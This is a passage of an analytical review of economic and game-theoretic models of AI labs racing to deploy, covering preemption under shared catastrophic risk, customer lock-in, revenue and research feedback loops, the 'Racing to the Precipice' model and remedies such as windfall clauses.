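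A disaster that ruins everybody changes the calculation, because a lab that waits no longer avoids it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this point. Two players, which may be countries or companies, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *p* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each player, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The first player to deploy expects

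(1 − *S*) *pV* − (1 − *p*) *D* − *I*,

and the second expects

*S* *pV* − (1 − *p*) *D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *p*) *D*, is the same for both, so it cancels when Tan compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) *p*), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose a system is 90% likely to be safe and costs 10 to deploy. Second place earns nothing, and each player loses 1,000 if the system causes ruin. Being first is better than being second if the system is worth more than about 11, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the system is worth 50, the first player expects to lose 65 and the second expects to lose 100, so each would rather be first. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper end of the region to about 233 but leaves the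 lower end at about 11, so Tan concludes that a bigger disaster does not deter anyone.

This conclusion depends on what happens if a player holds back. The loss of 100 is what it expects if its rival deploys immediately. If the rival would hold back too, there is no deployment today and no ruin today. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys now if this player does not, and count the outcome in which nobody deploys as zero. With nothing for second place, deploying is better only if

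*pV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) *D*.

A larger loss from ruin deters a player from deploying unless its rival is certain to deploy, because the loss drops out of this condition only when *q* is 1. In the example, a player should deploy if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to do so is above 65%. If the loss from ruin were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the chance would have to be above 82.5%.

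Even a player that is sure to lose the race may prefer to wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, with diminishing returns. Under that formula, if ten months of research make a system 90% safe, thirteen months make it 95% safe. A player that deploys today expects to lose 65. If it waits and its rival deploys in three months, it expects to lose only 50. Tan's comparison omits this possibility because it calculates the first and second players' payoffs for the same deployment date.

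Tan acknowledges leaving the value of waiting to later research and assuming a race in which the rival accelerates by default. Tan also accepts that if monitoring showed a rival to be far from ready, the leader would go back to weighing ordinary costs and benefits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose paper Tan discusses, model the decision before a race has begun and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. The two results are easier to reconcile if we read each of Tan's players as certain that the other is about to move.

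A careful lab may have another reason to hurry. If it believes its own system is safer than its rival's, being first lowers the risk, and Tan shows that the value of being first grows with how bad ruin would be. In the example, being first is worth 35 more than being second, or 135 more if the player thinks its rival's system is only 80% safe. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. It has the same weakness as before, because the rival's system is a danger today only if the rival would deploy it today.

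Tan proposes two remedies. One is to share the prize, but in the example the second-place player would need almost 48% of it, which leaves hardly anything to gain by winning. The other is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice what one player would lose from ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much as security against a global disaster, though a smaller sum would still discourage some deployments.

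### Whether AI customers stay put

For ordinary products, the restrained lab's loss depends on how much of the market the first lab keeps. In the example, early release became the only equilibrium when the first lab kept 75%. If some customers are unwilling to leave the first lab and the rest divide evenly between the two, keeping 75% requires half of all customers to be unwilling to leave, while fear of missing out requires only a quarter.

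Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lab might keep its customers. One is that AI agents learn their users' habits, so a user who switches has to train a new one. They also mention feedback from user data and from AI-assisted research, but cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that user data gives less of an advantage when learning soon levels off or rivals can get the same data. This corresponds to the case in Arthur's model where the popularity bonus stops growing. Customers in Arthur's model buy only once, whereas a company that pays for an AI model by use can choose again next month.

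Switching may still be expensive for a company that has built a product on one lab's model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model such a company. It has to adapt the lab's model to its product by writing instructions, connecting data and checking the results, and in the process it learns where the model fails and how to get good answers from it. This experience makes the same lab's next version cheaper to adapt. If the company can reuse the experience with another lab's model, the first lab finds it harder to keep the customer.

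Suppose a company would pay 10 to adapt the next model from its present supplier and 30 to adapt an unfamiliar one. A late lab has to offer a model worth 20 more to the company, or cut its price by 20. If only half of the present supplier's 20 advantage carries over to the new model, the late lab has to make up only 10. If the company already uses both labs' models, it has already paid for most of the adaptation, so the late lab has little to make up.

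The early lab's prices also affect the market the late lab enters. Xu and colleagues find that where learning is weak, the first lab charges a high fee while it can and then lets the customer leave, but where learning is strong, it starts with a low fee so that the customer gains experience and stays. A late lab therefore loses most in markets where adaptation takes a lot of skill that is useless elsewhere, and the customers it has to compete for there have been paying little.

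Some companies avoid depending on one lab by buying from several. Xu and colleagues mention Cursor, a programming tool that combines models from different developers. A company that does this can send a task to a new model as soon as it is good enough and send the next task to another. It has to maintain adaptations for several models, but a lab that releases late doesn't have to persuade it to drop the models it already uses. One programming tool is thin evidence about AI customers in general, and people who have taught a single assistant their preferences may behave differently.

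If customers move freely, a delay costs little more than the sales lost while it lasts. A lab that is forty days late loses at most 11% of a year's sales, even if every customer leaves for those forty days and then returns. If half of them never return, it loses more than half of the year's sales and starts the next year with half its customers.

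## Reinvested revenue: when a small gap grows

A lab that loses customers also loses money it could have spent on its next model. Better models bring in more revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better models, so a shortfall at any point leads to a further shortfall one generation later. How badly this hurts a restrained lab depends on how much of the shortfall carries over each time. If half of it does, the gap soon stops growing, but if all of it does, the gap grows without limit.

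### How much of the gap comes back

A simple condition separates these two cases. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a lab has 1% less research compute than its otherwise equal rivals. Let *a* be the elasticity of capability with respect to research compute, so that the lab's model is *a*% less capable. Let *b* be the elasticity of revenue with respect to relative capability, so that a lab whose model is 1% worse than its rivals' earns *b*% less. The lab then earns about *ab*% less than they do. If outside investors pay for a share *f* of every lab's compute, whatever its sales, only the remaining 1 − *f* shrinks with revenue. The lab therefore begins the next generation with a further compute shortfall, in percent, of

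*G* = *ab*(1 − *f*).

*G* is the loop gain, the fraction of a compute gap that returns as a further compute gap after passing through capability and revenue.

Now let the lab pay a safety tax *t* in every generation, measured in logarithms, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. The gap in each generation is the tax plus whatever comes back from the previous gap:

next gap = *t* + *G* × present gap.

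If *G* is below 1, the gap stops growing when it reaches

*t* / (1 − *G*).

With a tax of 0.10, close to the restrained lab's tenth, the gap settles at 0.20 if *G* is 0.5 and at 1.0 if *G* is 0.9. It never settles if *G* is 1 or more. The table converts these gaps into the restrained lab's research compute as a percentage of a rival's.

| Loop gain | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
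|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 66% | 52% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 61% | 37% | keeps falling |
| 1.2 | 90% | 48% | 7% | keeps falling |

A lab would find it hard to tell from its own accounts which row of the table describes it. After five generations, a lab with a loop gain of 0.9 has 66% of a rival's compute and one with a loop gain of 1.0 has 61%, but only the first lab's gap will level off.

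A one-time tax has a much milder effect. If the lab gives up a tenth of its compute for a single generation, the resulting gap of 0.10 is multiplied by the loop gain, *G*, in each later generation. The gap halves every generation if *G* is 0.5, and takes almost seven generations to halve if *G* is 0.9. So a lab might be able to recover from any single pause in a market where a permanent tax of a tenth would eventually take away most of its compute.

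The formula is accurate only for small gaps, and it overstates large ones if investors keep funding the lab. Suppose *ab* is 2 and investors pay for half of all compute, so that *G* is exactly 1. As the restrained lab's revenue falls, the investors' fixed contribution becomes a larger part of its budget and slows the decline. In an exact calculation, the lab settles at 63% of its rivals' research compute and 40% of their revenue. Investors might not keep paying the same amount to a lab that far behind.

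### What makes the loop weaker or stronger

Diminishing returns to compute lower *a*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an earlier argument by the same researchers that the gap between expensive and cheap models could shrink for this reason. They compared two developers, one whose spending on training compute grows exponentially and one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. If performance has an upper limit, the developer that spends more approaches it first and then has little left to gain, while the other is still catching up.

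Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its compute, and one lab always has ten times as much compute as another. When the larger lab's model gets 10% of questions wrong, the smaller lab's gets 32% wrong. After both labs increase their compute a hundredfold, the rates are 1% and 3.2%, so the gap has shrunk from 22 percentage points to about 2.

Customers may still see the gap grow if they use the models for long tasks. If a task has fifty steps and any error ruins it, the better model's success rate rises from about 0.5% to 60% over the same period, while the weaker model's rises from practically zero to 20%, so the gap grows to 40 points. Diminishing returns on a test score therefore don't guarantee a low loop gain, because *b* may rise while *a* falls.

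Imitation reduces the gap before it reaches customers. If a lab can copy a third of its rivals' advantage in each generation, a loop gain of 0.9 becomes 0.6, and the gap settles at 0.25 instead of 1.0. In Gan's limiting case, every lab publishes its findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier, so a lab that does less research doesn't fall behind the others.

Outside funding lowers the loop gain only if it responds less to relative capability than revenue does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that most of the labs' spending depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Those expectations presumably depend on whose model is best. Suppose *ab* is 0.9 and investors supply half the money. If they ignore relative capability, *G* is 0.45. If their funding falls by the same percentage as revenue,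 *G* is 0.9 again, and if it falls by twice that percentage, *G* is 1.35. In that last case, a lab that relies on investors could lose more from a small gap than a lab funded by its sales.

Ageing matters because a lead in data or hardware lasts only as long as the data and hardware stay useful. Suppose a lab trains on 40 units of public data, which every lab has, and 60 units of data from its own users. A lab with a tenth less user data has 6% less data overall. If user data went out of date twice as fast, each lab would have about half as much of it, and a lab with a tenth less user data would have only 4.3% less data overall. The ageing of hardware mostly affects how quickly a gap opens. A lab that replaces a quarter of its chips each year, and has a tenth less to spend in one year, ends that year with only 2.5% fewer chips. If the shortfall is permanent, slower replacement delays the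 gap but doesn't change its final size.

Fixed costs strengthen the loop. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find significant economies of scale and scope in AI models, which may make the market more concentrated even though competition among the leading companies is fierce. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose a lab earns 100 and spends 60 on serving its customers, 20 on salaries and the remaining 20 on research compute. If its revenue falls by 10%, the cost of serving customers falls to 54 but salaries stay at 20, which leaves 16 for research compute, a 20% cut. With *ab* at 0.45 and no outside capital, this would double the loop gain from 0.45 to 0.9.

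However, new companies have still entered the market. *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary of the research published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies at the frontier in October 2024. A wiki entry, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, also cites an entrant that reached the top within 17 months. A company that young has had little revenue to reinvest, so it must have relied mostly on outside capital and on what others had already discovered. This suggests that reinvested revenue had not shut newcomers out of the market by 2024. It is weaker evidence about the prospects of a lab that spends more on safety, because investors may be keener to fund a newcomer that is catching up than an established lab that is falling behind.

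### Learning curves and user data

Economists have studied a similar loop in industries where a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. In 1994, Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan published a model of two firms that compete on price for one buyer at a time. Each sale lowers the seller's unit cost until it reaches the bottom of its learning curve. They found conditions under which the firm that is ahead is more likely to make the next sale, and a longer lead raises its chance further. These conditions hold when firms care very little about future profits, or care about them almost as much as present profits. For firms in between, Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which the leader has no such advantage.

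Besides having a lower cost, the leader has more at stake than the follower, as in Vickers's series of patents under fierce price competition, so it may be willing to cut its price further to win the next sale. But the follower's disadvantage is limited if learning stops reducing costs at some point. Suppose a lab's cost of serving a customer falls by 1 with each sale, from 10 to a minimum of 5. A leader with five sales has a cost of 5, and a follower with three has a cost of 7. If the follower can win two more customers at a price of 5, it loses 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and then its cost equals the leader's. A restrained lab in this position needs enough money to cover a loss of 3, and the leader must not undercut it in the meantime.

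In 2010, David Besanko and three co-authors added forgetting to this kind of model. They found that learning and forgetting together can produce anything from a mild lead to lasting dominance by one firm. Forgetting doesn't simply cancel learning, even though the leader has more to forget. The outcome may depend partly on what the firms expect of each other, because the same costs and demand can support more than one equilibrium.

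The example shows how forgetting can preserve a lead. Suppose each lab forgets one sale's worth of experience per quarter and makes one sale per quarter. The leader stays at the bottom of its curve. Without forgetting, the follower would have caught up in two quarters, but now it stays two steps behind unless it takes customers from the leader.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply similar reasoning to data from AI users. They describe a "flywheel" in which a better AI model attracts more use, which produces feedback data that makes the next model better. They measure the flywheel's strength by dividing how efficiently a lab turns use into training data by how quickly the data goes out of date. In their simulations of four labs, when this ratio is below about 1.5, a lab that starts with 10% more data than the others gradually loses its advantage,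 and the four end up with equal market shares. Above that threshold, the advantage grows until that lab has the whole market.

Zhang and Zhang chose their baseline ratio of 1.2 to lie below the threshold, so it is not evidence of where the real market lies. The threshold of 1.5 is also uncertain, because it rests on their simulations alone. They derive a formula for the threshold, but with their baseline values it implies that the market should tip to one lab, while the simulations show a stable market. The formula also counts a lagging lab's faster loss of value as a stabilising force, although elsewhere in the paper the same loss drives laggards into what Zhang and Zhang call a "death spiral".

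Two other simulations are more relevant to a restrained lab because they model lasting differences in effort rather than a head start. In one, a lab permanently raises its research investment by half and takes nearly the whole market within five years. In the other, a lab with a quarter of the market stops research and loses almost all of its share within three years. However, Zhang and Zhang also say its share falls by 23% a year, which would leave it with about half after three years, so the size of the loss is unclear. A lagging lab that triples its research effort for four years wins back only part of what it lost.

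So a lab that permanently invests less than its rivals can lose nearly everything, even in a market that is stable against a 10% head start. In the loop-gain formula, too, single setbacks fade at a gain of 0.9, but a permanent 10% tax leaves a lab with 37% of its rivals' research compute.

### What anyone has measured

The best estimate of *a* comes from data on how models improve with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In a regression across models, 1% more training compute is associated with a score about 0.065 points higher. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so *a* is about 6.5, which is large only because of this scale. A tax of 0.10 lowers the restrained lab's score by about two thirds of a point, and by their account one point separates Claude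 Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8.

This estimate covers training compute, but much of a lab's research compute goes into experiments. If those experiments produce better algorithms and labs keep them secret, a lab with permanently less compute will also end up with worse algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that improving algorithms by a given percentage helps as much as increasing training compute by the same percentage, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. On those assumptions, *a* could as much as double in the long run, to about 13.

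There appears to be no published measurement of *b*. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but we can't infer from this how much a single lab would lose by falling behind, because every lab's models were improving and the whole market was growing. They don't estimate how a lab's budget responds to its capability, and they list how its financing costs respond among the data they would like to have.

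Given *a*, we can at least calculate how large *b* would have to be for the gap to grow without limit. If *a* is 6.5 and labs pay for all their compute out of revenue, the loop gain reaches 1 when falling one point behind costs a lab about 14% of its revenue. If investors who ignore relative capability pay for half the compute, the required loss rises to about 26%. If *a* is 13 and labs again pay for all their compute out of revenue, it is about 7%. A lab could plausibly lose that much from a one-point gap if its customers switch easily, but it might not if they have built products around its models, at least for a model generation or two.

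Zhang and Zhang assume a value for customers' sensitivity in their simulation rather than estimating it from sales. With that value and four equal labs, a lab that improves its model by 1% gains about 1.9% in market share. Their capability scale differs from the Epoch index, so multiplying 1.9 by 6.5 would be meaningless.

It isn't clear whether competition makes *b* larger or smaller. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the same 1% improvement raises a lab's market share by 1.25% with two labs and 1.9% with four, because rivals hold more of the customers when there are four. But *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that competition between two developers can make revenue respond less to capability as both developers grow. A lab with a better model may win more customers but earn less from each.

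### AI that speeds up AI research

A lab can also use its models to write code and run experiments for its own research. This creates a second loop that doesn't need customers. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which let the lab train better AI with the same compute.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop produces a self-sustaining acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. AI progress then speeds up without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. The first quantity is the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. They put this at about 1, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year. The second is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They set the third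 at 6.5, the same value they use for compute.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. To see how close the labs are, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

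A loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still widen a gap between labs. On these figures, the research loop returns about 0.56 of any shortfall, so under the loop-gain formula, a tax of 0.10 grows into a gap in research effort of about 0.23. The restrained lab would end up with 79% of its rivals' research effort. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the loop returns only 0.28, the gap is about 0.14, and the lab would end up with 87%. Both results assume that the lab can't copy its rivals' algorithms and that the gap has had years to build up.

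The two loops reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to let revenue pay for more compute and data, and they note that it can describe a single firm as well as a whole economy. In the extended model, the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the same is true of gaps between labs, a revenue loop of 0.30 and a research loop of 0.56 have a combined gain of 0.86. The revenue loop alone would turn a tax of 0.10 into a gap of 0.14, and the research loop alone would turn it into 0.23. Together they would produce a gap of 0.71, leaving the lab with less than half of its rivals' research effort. Small errors in either estimate matter a great deal here, because the gap would grow without limit if the combined gain were 0.14 higher.

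The research loop also seems to be getting stronger. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year of models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That increase suggests OpenAI expects this use of compute to work, though it doesn't prove that it does.

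Bottlenecks may slow the loop. If progress depends on large experiments, a lab with better AI researchers still has to wait for chips. AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can improve by at most a factor of two. A leader that reaches such a limit first keeps its advantage only until the follower reaches it too. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that speed up AI research from the broad ones that customers pay for. If a leader improves mainly in the narrow skills, its research can move well ahead for some time before its rivals lose any sales.

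Even if a gap doesn't reinforce itself, the same delay leaves a lab further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a lab pauses once for forty days, then follows its rivals' path forty days behind them. If capability rises by one point a month, the lab is about 1.3 points behind. If AI-assisted research triples everyone's pace, the same forty-day delay puts it about 4 points behind. Customers compare the models on sale at the same time, so the larger gap would give the lab correspondingly less revenue to put into its next model.

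## Racing to the precipice: giving up safety to finish first

A lab that has fallen behind can try to catch up by spending less on safety, which may set off a race to the bottom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models where such a race ends. It began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, each lab has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other labs' safety levels do not affect this risk.

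A safe win is worth 1 to the lab that wins and 1 − *e* to each of its rivals, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a lab minds a rival's safe win. A lab with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a lab with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The prize for finishing first is therefore *e*, the difference between winning safely and having a rival win safely.

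Capability and safety use the same scale, so a capability lead of 0.1 equals a tenth of what a lab would gain by dropping from full safety to none. If µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a lab could gain by reducing safety, but if µ is small, the lab that takes the fewest precautions will probably win.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that every lab knows every other lab's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its project succeeds. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to stay behind as long as

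*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *D*/*e*, or full safety if its lead, *D*, is at least *e*. Choosing a higher level would encourage the runner-up to overtake it.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, it can raise its safety level to 0.25, which lowers the chance of disaster to 75%. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.15, for an expected payoff of just under 0.15. Its expected payoff from staying behind is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so it has no reason to overtake.

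These risks are very high for a lab that is already ahead. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader needs a lead of 0.4 before it can be fully safe. If two labs are exactly level and have any enmity above zero, neither can take any safety precautions, so disaster is certain whichever one wins.

### What the labs know

Armstrong and colleagues also consider labs that know less, including the extreme case where no lab knows even its own capability. They thought the extreme case was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

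All *n* labs then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one lab lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it, so it gains ε*es*/µ. Its own project also becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, so the cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If this is above 1, every lab chooses full safety.

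In the intermediate case, each lab knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A lab with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at full safety. Stronger labs are more careful because they will probably win anyway, and weaker labs take more risks.

The table applies the paper's formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the labs might have.

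| Labs | Enmity | µ | No lab knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 38% | 76% | 59% |

Higher enmity raises the danger because it makes winning more valuable compared with a rival's safe victory. Adding labs usually raises it too. If capabilities are public, the leader's average lead over the second-best lab is µ/(*n* + 1), so the top two tend to be closer when there are more labs. If no lab knows any capabilities, even its own, then each lab in a large field has a small chance of winning, so it expects to lose little by being careless.

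Adding labs can instead lower the risk when labs know only their own capability and µ is large. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two labs to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak labs take risks in this case, and a weak lab is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Gan reviews later models of how a larger number of labs divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety.

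Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far apart the labs are. If two labs with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, and each knows only its own capability, the stronger lab chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both know how close they are, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. But if their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 55% to 20%, because the stronger lab learns that it is far enough ahead to choose a higher safety level and still win.

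On average, the harm from discovering a close race is larger when capability matters a lot and enmity is high. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would be safest if no lab knew anything about capabilities, including its own. That holds throughout their model, but in the abstract of their 2016 article they make the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

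### Adding luck

The most obvious unrealistic feature is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model and added luck. Their players are two states, but the mathematics is the same for two labs. If a lab's score is lower than its rival's by *g*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*mg*)),

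where *m* is decisiveness. At an *m* of 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, as before.

Luck makes the most difference when labs are evenly matched. If two equal labs know they are equal, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With an enmity of 1, they choose full safety at an *m* of 2, but a level of only 0.2 at an *m* of 10. When luck decides most races, cutting corners hardly improves a lab's chances, so it isn't worth the danger.

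This changes the conclusion about information. In one numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Public knowledge is dangerous because labs may discover that they are level, but level labs quickly become more careful as luck grows, while labs that know only their own capability respond more slowly. It is still at least as safe for labs not to know even their own capability.

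These results assume that each lab chooses only once. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where labs can watch one another over time and react, hidden capabilities can make restraint harder to sustain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The mistaken belief about a hidden rival had made the race worse. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were behind in a close race, and they sped up their own satellite programme. These cases make both mechanisms plausible, but they are weak tests because the missile race had no single winner, and building more missiles isn't the same as taking less care with each one.

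It is also hard to know how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology becomes better understood, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast how long the work would take. But the amount needed was the same for every country, so uncertainty about it did little to improve a slower country's chances of winning.

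### Sharing the winnings

If enmity makes labs neglect safety, they could reduce it by agreeing to share the prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which labs promise to give away much of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

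Let τ be the share of the winnings that every lab pledges, and let *d* be how much labs mind the money going to good causes, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity from *e* to

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.25 without a pledge. If *d* is 0.2 and both labs pledge half of the winnings, effective enmity falls to 0.22 and the leader's safety rises to 0.45. A pledge of 79% is enough for full safety. The leader then gives away most of the winnings, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84 because it no longer faces a 75% chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.76.

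Bova and colleagues find that labs often gain by joining the clause even before they know who will lead, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. In their design, the clause takes effect only if every lab joins, so no lab has to give up its winnings alone.

A leader might even gain by pledging alone, although Bova and colleagues don't examine this. If the leader alone pledges everything in the example, the runner-up is less eager to overtake, because it minds a donation half as much as it minds the leader's profit. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.5, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

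Sharing does much less for evenly matched labs. If luck plays no part in the race, two such labs choose zero safety unless they pledge everything, because any remaining prize is enough reason to give up safety. A partial pledge does help when luck matters. At an *m* of 10 and an enmity of 1, if both labs pledge half, their safety rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because a lab that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to collect. Bova and colleagues take this concern from the original proposal. The labs must also believe in advance that the winner will pay, or the pledge won't change how they race.

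### What a lab without a lead gives up

Much of the danger in this model comes from the assumption that any increase in safety reduces speed. Some safety work also makes a product better, as it did with InstructGPT. If the first 0.3 of safety did not slow a lab down, no lab would gain by going below 0.3, and the chance of disaster between two evenly matched labs would be 70% instead of 100%. Those labs would still give up every precaution that did slow them down.

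The labs in the model also choose their safety level once and keep to it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a lab might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their current work was dangerous. This would help most if every lab's leaders came to believe it at about the same time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that if two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back from deploying unless it catches up with the leader. A leader facing such a laggard can be more careful than *D*/*e* suggests.

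Surprisingly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that labs are less careful when a loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster than when only the winner's can. When total safety depends on both players, each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but still gives up speed to take them. If nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 1, and both players' safety counts equally, each player chooses half as much safety as before, so a level that would have been 0.6 becomes 0.3.

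Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the state wins. Pausing makes a state fully safe but slower, though it can still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

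Their formulas show how much a lead matters. Suppose the loser gets nothing and luck plays a fairly small part, as in their first example. If two labs are level, one that pauses while the other races wins only 18% of the time, and pausing is its best response only if *C* is at least 8.9. If its lead is large enough to win 88% of the time at equal effort, it still wins 62% of the time when it alone pauses, and pausing is its best response if *C* is at least 1.4. At a *C* of 2, the leader pauses even though it knows its rival will race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

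A lab without a lead fares worst when a model assumes that only one lab wins and that luck plays little part. The table shows the effect on a restrained lab that is level with one rival and insists on 0.1 more safety than the two would otherwise choose. It uses the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 1, but the calculation isn't theirs. The table compares a rival that keeps its safety unchanged with one that sees the restrained lab's commitment and chooses its best response.

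| Decisiveness (*m*) | Usual safety | Chance of winning, rival unchanged | Expected payoff | Chance of winning, rival responds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 40% | −4% | 45% | +9% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 27% | −19% | 39% | +17% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.7% | −95% | 18% | +27% |

If the rival doesn't respond, restraint hardly hurts the lab when *m* is 4. The lab wins less often, but its project is more likely to succeed when it does win, and the two effects nearly cancel. When *m* is 50, restraint is ruinous because the lab almost never wins.

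If the rival does respond, the restrained lab is better off in every row. A rival facing a slower opponent has less need to skimp on safety, so it becomes safer and slower too. At an *m* of 10, the rival's safety rises from 0.20 to about 0.26. The restrained lab still wins less than half the time, but it gains more from the safer race than it loses by being slower.

Even without any luck, a lab that is level with its rival loses nothing in expected payoff by showing restraint, because its expected payoff from a race certain to end in disaster was already zero. Suppose that enmity is 0.4 and the lab commits to a safety level of 0.5. Its rival is then certain to win, but needs to set its own safety only slightly below 0.5. The restrained lab's expected payoff is 0.3, compared with 0 if both labs gave up all safety.

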